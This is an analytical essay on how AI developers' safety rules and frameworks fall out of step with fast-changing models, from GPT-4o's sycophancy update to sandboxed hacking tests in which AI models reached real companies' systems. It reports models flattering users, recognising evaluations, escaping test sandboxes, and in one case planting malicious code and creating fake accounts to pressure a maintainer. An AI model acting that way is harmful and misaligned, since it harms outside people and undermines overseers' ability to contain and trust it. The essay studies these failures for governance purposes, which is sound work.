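Since 2025, several incidents and the investigations that followed have revealed enough about AI developers' daily work to judge some of their rules against it.

Leveson describes three ways a rule can go wrong: it can be flawed from the start, overtaken by change or badly adapted. A sound rule can also fail because the people responsible did not carry it out, in which case rewriting it would not help.

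| Case | Rule or practice | Time out of step | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Launch checks that looked mainly for malicious use | About five days in public use | Overtaken by change |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | No technical report while a model is "experimental" | 22 days without a safety document | Flawed from the start |
| Anthropic's tests of research ability | Test scores help to show that risk is low | Unresolved | Overtaken by change |
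| Tests of how models behave | Behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use | Unresolved | Being overtaken |
| The EU's AI Act | Research before release is exempt | Unresolved | Probably overtaken |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | The test network has no internet access | About seven months | Sound rule, not carried out |
| UK government hacking tests | Internet access is on as standard | Unknown | Overtaken by change |
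| OpenAI's hacking tests | The sandbox contains the model | Unknown | Overtaken by change |
| OpenAI's September pause | Containment rules revised after the July break-in | Weeks | Possibly badly adapted |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Declare it when progress doubles because of AI | Up to four months | Sound rule, probably applied late |

The companies disclosed most of these cases themselves, so the list cannot be used to estimate how common such mismatches are. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will also seem to have more of them than one that does not.

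### An update that seemed too small to announce

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version proved sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the launch procedure in unusual detail.

OpenAI ran automated tests of every candidate model's mathematics, coding and chat, and experienced staff spent time talking to it. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those tests more to follow overall progress than to stop a launch. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage.

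By then people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery is a nuisance in a model that helps with spreadsheets, but it can do real damage when someone is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. The checks that could block a launch mostly tested for misuse by malicious users rather than for this kind of harm.

OpenAI had also changed the training by combining several improvements that had each looked good alone, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often like to be agreed with, so rewarding their approval can also reward flattery. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The mix of rewards is also a control algorithm, and this was a bad modification of it, like the edit to SOHO's A_CONFIG_N procedure that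 left out the restart function.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, which might have caught the mistake. The user trial could not make up for this because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had just begun to reward, so a good result partly showed that the training had worked as intended. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the trial liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

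By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to announce subtle updates as well as large ones.

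The shift to personal advice makes this mainly a case of a rule overtaken by change, but the launch process had a weakness before that shift. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, yet no launch test covered it. The new use made that gap more serious. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter explanation, put more weight on the difficulty of giving 500 million weekly users one default personality. That difficulty is real, but the longer account is more useful because it identifies a decision that someone could have made differently.

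OpenAI published safety documents for big new launches and checked for severe risks in models that might be at the frontier. But it expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### A model released as an experiment

*Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 as part of Google's most intelligent family of models. The model went straight to the top of LMArena, a public leaderboard. The "Experimental" label mattered because Google published technical reports only for models that it considered past the experimental stage (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*).

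On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report. Critics considered this a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit the year before. Google published a model card, a short document on a model's abilities, limitations and safety, on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. An AI governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

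Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes one detailed technical report for each family of models, and that this one would follow when the 2.5 series became generally available. It also said it would publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, including one soon. When Google updated the card on 9 May, it had not yet published the full report.

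No one had violated Google's own rule. The rule depended on a label that Google chose, and took no account of how capable the model was or how many people could use it. It was flawed from the start because it allowed Google to postpone its report for as long as it kept the label.

If Google's earlier experimental models were all rough prototypes, the rule may have been reasonable until an experimental model led the field, because a detailed report on a prototype could be obsolete within weeks. Critics would say Google broke a sound promise, but that depends on whether its promises covered experimental releases. Still, a safety document that people get three weeks after they start using a model is hard to reconcile with the purpose of either rule.

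### Tests that ran out of room

A developer that tests a model on time can still learn little if the test is too easy. In its August 2026 risk report, which covered February to July, Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from AI-automated research at "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

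A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it. If one model solves 48 of 50 tasks and its successor solves 49, readers can't tell from the scores whether the successor is slightly or vastly better. The level gauge at Texas City had the same problem, since it could not show how far the liquid had risen above its range. The gauge's range was too short from the start, whereas the AI tests were hard enough until the models improved.

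The problem appears in more than one report. *wunan's shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, quotes an observation that all the AI research tests in an Anthropic system card (the safety document for a model) were close to saturation. In November, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

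Staff who see a score of 49 out of 50 know that the test can no longer rule anything out, so a saturated test does not by itself give false reassurance. The danger is that the procedure may still require a verdict, and the company then has to find other grounds for it. METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February, and at first found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version.

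This is the clearest case of change overtaking a rule, because a test can become obsolete without anyone editing or misusing it. Developers can also see this coming, and could start building a replacement once any model scores above, say, 70 per cent. But a good test of long research tasks takes months to build, and at the present pace it may stay useful for only one or two new models.

### Tests that the models recognize

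Harder tasks would not help if a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

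Anthropic's own figure for the same model is much lower because it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least six out of ten for awareness of being tested in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36, 35 and 32 per cent. A score of six requires internal activity that links the idea of a test with a concrete choice the model makes. AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic counted those in which the idea also seemed to affect what the model did.

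Neither figure shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. Anthropic allows its models to remark that a situation looks like a test, and asks them to behave the same way in either case. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers cannot correct for it. That estimate gets harder to make as a model suspects tests more often. If it suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs, testers have only four left for comparison.

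The assumption that behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use is therefore becoming less well supported, and this time testers noticed before anyone had traced an accident to it. Months earlier, researchers had interviewed 25 experts for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* to map how oversight might degrade, which in Leveson's terms was a search for signposts. But there is no planned response, that is, no rule for how much a developer should discount a good result when the model probably knew it was being tested.

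### Models at work before release

Rules tied to a model's public launch miss the period when only the company's own staff use it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which evaluators examined the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The gap between internal use and release can also mislead outsiders about how fast the work is moving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a chart of Anthropic's public models could suggest steady progress with a single jump at the first Mythos model. Adding the unreleased models to the chart rules out that reading. A regulator who dated each model by its launch could have believed for months that nothing had changed.

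In July 2026, AI models caused harm before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, and one of the Claude models that got into other organizations' systems was an internal research model. Safeguards that start at public launch, such as filters against misuse by customers, could not have prevented either incident.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such testing because of an exemption for research.

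The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A hacking test in a sandbox looks like exempt research when it begins. The drafters had little reason to consider whether it becomes real-world testing when the model reaches a stranger's server without anyone intending it. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

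The exemption exists because researchers who needed approval for every experiment would run fewer of them, including fewer safety tests. It was reasonable as long as a failed test could damage only the tester's own computers. That assumption has not been safe since July 2026, so the exemption is probably out of date, although a court might still read the existing wording broadly enough to deal with the change.

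### Test networks that were not closed

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic started to check the records of its own hacking tests, found signs of possible internet access, and suspended all such tests the same day (Mexico Business News, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations in three tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, noted that Anthropic was the second major AI company to make such a disclosure that month.

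The tests were supposed to take place in a simulated network with no internet connection, and the instructions to Claude said so. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. But Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests had misunderstood each other, and the models had internet access. Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

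Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents. The agents missed a batch, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

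A controller who knew about the open connection would have stopped the tests, so the immediate fault was in the process model. The rule that such tests run offline was sound, but for about seven months after the first incident nobody established whether the partner's environment complied. As with the pilots' training before the Überlingen collision, one organization passed an assumption to another, and apparently nobody was responsible for checking it.

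Another disclosure in the August Risk Report seems to be of the same type. According to the ai.rud.is blog, Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons, and revised an earlier risk rating as a result.

Anthropic's response to the break-ins included a temporary halt in training, stronger security protocols and organizational changes, according to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents, which followed a misconfiguration, from one at AISI, where the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose.

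In July, AISI challenged Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people or organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

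AISI's hacking tests allowed internet access by default at the time. The testers knew this, so better information about the network would not have helped. The practice was probably acceptable while models were too weak to attack anybody, but it became dangerous as they improved and the rule stayed the same. AISI has since ended default internet access and strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring.

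AISI and Anthropic also studied why the model behaved as it did. An open connection would have done no damage if Mythos 5 had respected the limits of its task, so the model's training may have been at fault. AISI (2026) accepts that alignment failures contributed, but holds that a test environment must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". This is the right priority because the test was meant to find out what the model would do, so its safety should not have depended on the model behaving well.

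*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports a criticism of OpenAI's checks in the Hugging Face break-in. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on a static assessment made at the start of the test. A long-running task can create new risks as the model acquires capabilities, so in his view each change should prompt a reassessment of what the model can do, which tools it has and whether the task should continue. This would be management of change applied within a single run. People could not reassess fast enough for a model that works through the night, so most of the reassessment would have to be automatic.

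OpenAI had written in 2025 that a model good at hacking might get past a sandbox, so in this case change overtook a practice with a known weakness. That judgement is provisional. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports in August, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) still listed things that OpenAI had not disclosed.

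OpenAI tightened its rules that month, and the new monitoring was meant to stop a run automatically if a model in training reached the internet. In September a research model still gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs offline, and according to *Managing frontier AI risk* the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

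Of the cases in this group, this one comes closest to a badly adapted rule, because the July incident had shown the need for isolation and the first revision did not secure it. But the August rules may equally have been adequate on paper and not yet in force everywhere, in which case the cause was revision lag. Either way, OpenAI was willing to stop its most valuable work for eleven days over limited access, and similar caution might have helped the refinery that kept restarting its tower after abnormal levels.

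### A threshold between reports

The last of the five assumptions is that people can review work as fast as it is done. Anthropic's policy provides for the case in which they cannot, with a threshold that is met when AI doubles the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it, and that it is measured against the company's best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.

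The public August Risk Report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

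METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR concluded in its wider assessment, published the same day, that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its evaluators had worked from internal data and interviews since 12 August, without using the unreleased models. They were not unanimous, and said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A composite of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9. Uncertainty in the scores alone gave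 a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI, which it described as a subjective estimate.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

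Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concludes from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also estimates what a doubling would mean for the people doing the work. A model's capability depends on better algorithms as well as on computing power, so if computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each:

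progress in algorithms = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computers, progress grows with the square root of labour, so doubling progress requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times. Cotra therefore estimates the speed-up in researchers' labour at four to nine times when the doubling began, and perhaps ten times now, because new ideas get harder to find. In informal polls in October, staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times on average.

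The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but both are weak. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Commenting on an earlier claim of this kind, wunan cited a METR study in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. Cotra deliberately simplified her formula and calls the result very uncertain. Even if the real figure is only four, researchers would produce in a week what used to take them a month, while a reviewer given 30 days to comment would have no more hours than before.

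Anthropic wrote its rule for exactly this situation, so the rule was not outdated. It was sound, but the company probably applied it late. Staff had an estimate close to the threshold of exactly two, but it had a wide margin of error, and such a threshold is hard to apply when reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The rule's wording about what the company expects was meant to help with this by allowing a declaration before the measurements are conclusive. In the company's favour, it gave METR far more access than outsiders usually get, and outside forecasters had also expected much less acceleration.

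At the beginning of November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If its July models had already met it, the declaration came almost four months late. METR's verdict on those models took 113 days to become public. At twice the old pace, about as much changed in that time as previously would have in seven and a half months.

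## How AI developers revise their procedures

In October 2024, Anthropic added to its policy the threshold that it declared late in November 2026, and it changed the wording in four later versions. Anthropic writes in the July 2026 changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". AI developers revise their safety frameworks, sometimes every month, but it is harder to establish whether they revise them soon enough and whether the new versions are as protective as the old ones.

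### Three frameworks since 2023

| Date | Version | Main change | Reason or prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First policy, with safeguards tied to levels of capability | Expected capabilities |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Less specific rules for tests and safeguards; full assessments every six months, not three | A year of using the first version |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Expected capabilities |
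| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Anthropic thought insider theft added little risk; a new model was eight days away |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Company plans separated from advice to the whole industry; Risk Reports introduced | Competitors |
| Apr–July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Reworded thresholds; more power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Readers' comments and practical problems |
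| Dec 2023 | OpenAI beta | Four tracked risks, each with four levels | Expected capabilities |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Two levels kept, High and Critical; persuasion no longer tracked | Faster model improvement; competitors |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI rules outside the framework | Stronger isolation and monitoring during research | The Hugging Face break-in and a new capability |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1 | First Critical Capability Levels | Expected capabilities |
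| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2 | Recommended security levels; an approach to deceptive models | Experience and outside advice |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind 3 | New level for harmful manipulation; reviews of some large internal deployments | Experience and expected capabilities |
| Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Section on governance | To set out who decides |

Before August 2026, none of the three companies gave a harmful incident as its reason for a revision. They made most revisions after experience with the previous text or in anticipation of a stronger model. No revision seems to have come from a fixed review date, although Anthropic's second version arrived about a year after its first.

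Smaller corrections can be quick. After Anthropic published Version 3.0, readers pointed out that its threshold for faster AI progress could also be read as a doubling of researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified 37 days later that it meant a doubling of progress in overall AI capabilities. By the square-root formula that Cotra used, doubling researchers' productivity with the same computers would speed up progress only about 1.4 times, so the productivity reading would have triggered the rule much earlier.

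OpenAI changed its working rules much faster than its framework. It announced new isolation and monitoring rules 28 days after disclosing the break-in, while the framework above them still dated from April 2025. Leveson describes this pattern, in which lower levels add rules while higher ones are slow to change. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reported that the company considered its original framework from December 2023 obsolete for models that can hack on their own. In its own announcement, OpenAI used milder language and promised an approach that would extend beyond the current framework.

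### How far the frameworks fell behind

With regular reviews, the average age of a rule is L + T/2, where T is the time between revisions and L is the time from drafting to use. Multiplying this age in months by the number of new models per month gives the average number of models the rule does not yet account for.

The developers do not publish L, so the table assumes two months. It counts only models that a company presented as its best at launch, and counts a family released together as one model. It also assumes that launches are evenly spaced and that each revision covers everything released before its drafting began.

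| Interval | Months | New top models | Models missing on average | At worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 13 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 3.0 | 16 | 6 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenAI beta to version 2 | 16 | 3 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Google DeepMind 1 to 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Google DeepMind 2 to 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind 3 to 3.1 | 7 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Anthropic launched three models in the first interval (Claude 2.1, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and six in the second, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. Its average backlog nearly doubled because it launched models more often and took longer to rewrite the policy. To return to a backlog of two models, it would have had to rewrite the policy about every seven months. Google DeepMind revised about that often, but its backlog still doubled in the last interval because it launched two models instead of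 one.

OpenAI released o3 the day after it published the April 2025 framework, and released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 before the end of that year. Sixteen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI announced that it would revise it.

Anthropic appears to revise its policy faster when all nine versions are counted, with an average of 128 days between them. If the revisions had been evenly spaced, the wait between them would have added 64 days to the policy's average age. It actually added about 132 days, because two of the gaps lasted 392 and 286 days while the last four revisions came within five months. Even 132 days is an underestimate, since most of the small versions changed only a few clauses.

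These figures compare one interval with another but do not measure danger. A new model may leave every clause of a broad framework valid, and a minor update, such as the one that made GPT-4o flattering, can matter more than a launch. The count also omits models that only staff use, although staff may have them for months.

### The tests that finished three days late

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it also published four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version:

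- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without amending the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
- Some tests left out basic ways to bring out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
- In one area, the tests were not explicitly designed to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned.

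Anthropic was to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold. The tests' sixfold margin was meant to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, so that a model that passed would still be safe at the next test. This applies the condition that a rule's margin must exceed the change between reviews.

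Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It changed its practice in response to one, and now tracks the missing test techniques, but for the other three it changed its policy instead. The new policy allowed six months between full assessments, settled the ambiguity about the autonomy tasks, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates of how further development would affect capability.

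The company explained that the three-month deadline had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. This is reasonable, because a bad test on time can be worse than a good one a few weeks late. But extending the deadline from three months to six adds six weeks to the average age of the results, and a fixed allowance of two weeks would have covered a delay of three days.

Dropping the sixfold margin was a bigger loss, because it left the policy with no figure for how much a model could change before the last tests became too old to rely on. Anthropic said it could not confidently predict such a margin, so keeping the number would have given false precision. Outsiders know about these lapses only because Anthropic looked for them and published the list.

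### Slowing the work so that rules can catch up

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work while they strengthened their safeguards. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI explained on 18 August that it then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. By then it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

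This was management of change applied after the fact, and work waited until it met the new rule. Safety research had priority for the new environments. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so keeping the rules current also takes computing power continuously.

In November, OpenAI described two reviews, one before staff use and one before release. They are like the checks a refinery makes before restarting a changed process. The first is the more important addition because older checks often came only at release. Neither review would have stopped the July break-in, because it happened during research.

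Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after its own July incidents. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two more steps, one of which was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's next model. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues.

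The other step is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the wait as a first step towards a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. A 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Extending the wait to 60 to 90 days would delay the first by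 about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. The agreement between the two analyses is weak confirmation because both depend on the same assumptions about how AI research speeds up.

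Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland also wants a pause and an international agreement, but sees some value in the short wait as practice for a longer one.

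For keeping procedures current, the date of superintelligence matters less than whether a new rule is ready when a new model comes into use. If a rule takes two months to write and put into practice, a 14-day wait covers less than a quarter of that time. Anthropic's outside reviewers may send their comments up to 37 days after the board receives a Risk Report, so researchers could be using a model for more than three weeks before the comments arrive. A 60-day wait would be long enough for both delays, but it would help only if people used the time to check the rules, and Anthropic's commitment doesn't restrict other uses of the model during the wait.

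### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a company did only the minimum yearly review, a rule that takes two months to revise would be eight months old on average.

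Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A signatory assesses its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is, or will be, materially less adequate. These grounds include serious incidents, changes in how the company develops models and safeguards that are becoming less effective. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

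The European rule is better designed for work that changes quickly. Its list of grounds for revision resembles Leveson's signposts. The list includes changes that a company can foresee, so a developer should sometimes act before the work changes. But the company decides whether the grounds exist. SB 53 makes revisions visible, which helps outsiders notice a weaker rule, but the company may already be following it by then.

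Both laws determine which models they cover partly by the computing power used to train them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet these laws, uses computing thresholds, while OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but it goes out of date as better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power.

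California has yet to decide much of how it will apply the law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, adds deadlines for oversight but not for revising frameworks. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start without a common standard. If they begin with each company's own framework, they could certify that staff are following an outdated rule.

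In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concludes that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially now that risks emerge earlier, during development. AISI wants to work with developers on better practices, which could later become formal standards, but it does not plan to impose requirements.

Amodei's proposed legislation would go further by requiring a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. This would tie reviews to changes rather than dates, as American refineries already do.

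### Whether revision means loosening

Critics suspect that developers weaken a commitment just as it begins to constrain them. Their best evidence is Anthropic's May 2025 revision of AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards the company had promised to apply to more dangerous models. The security standard had excluded only theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded theft by sophisticated insiders in general, and eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

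Anthropic reasoned that its main biological threat was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a widely shared jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the model. That may be right about the probabilities, but a company can patch a jailbreak and cannot recall a stolen model. The argument would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had recorded it before it needed the exception.

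Two months earlier, Anthropic had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

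Developers reply that they wrote the early rules for weaker models, partly by guesswork. The first version of Anthropic's policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. It then decided that these abilities, at the level first considered, did not require the stronger safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. If a company could never correct such a guess, its safety staff would soon be working on the wrong problems.

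In the article accompanying Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says the rewrite draws on more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI prefers honesty about a company's limits to commitments the company would not keep. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

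A new model gives developers their best reason to re-examine a rule and also their strongest temptation to relax it, so the timing of a revision cannot settle the dispute.

### Applying a test to two revisions

STAMP separates a safety constraint from the control algorithm that enforces it, so an analyst can check whether a company's revision relaxed the constraint or changed only the steps. The analyst writes down the constraint in the words of the old text, then looks for anything that the old text forbade and the new text allows, given the same model and the same danger. If there is anything, the company has relaxed the constraint, and the analyst should ask whether the company had learned that the danger was smaller or had only found the rule inconvenient.

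Using the old wording matters because almost any revision passes if the constraint is as broad as "avoid a catastrophe". Anthropic's change on insider theft, for example, keeps that broad constraint if the company's argument is correct, but relaxes the narrower requirement that sophisticated insiders be unable to steal the model.

In August 2026, OpenAI kept an existing constraint and strengthened the steps for meeting it. The old text required OpenAI to sufficiently minimize the risks of a Critical model during development, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the research it considered most dangerous. The new rules extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which sufficiently capable models used tools, and to all other use of Astra with tools. They also required stronger isolation. These changes allowed nothing that the old text had forbidden.

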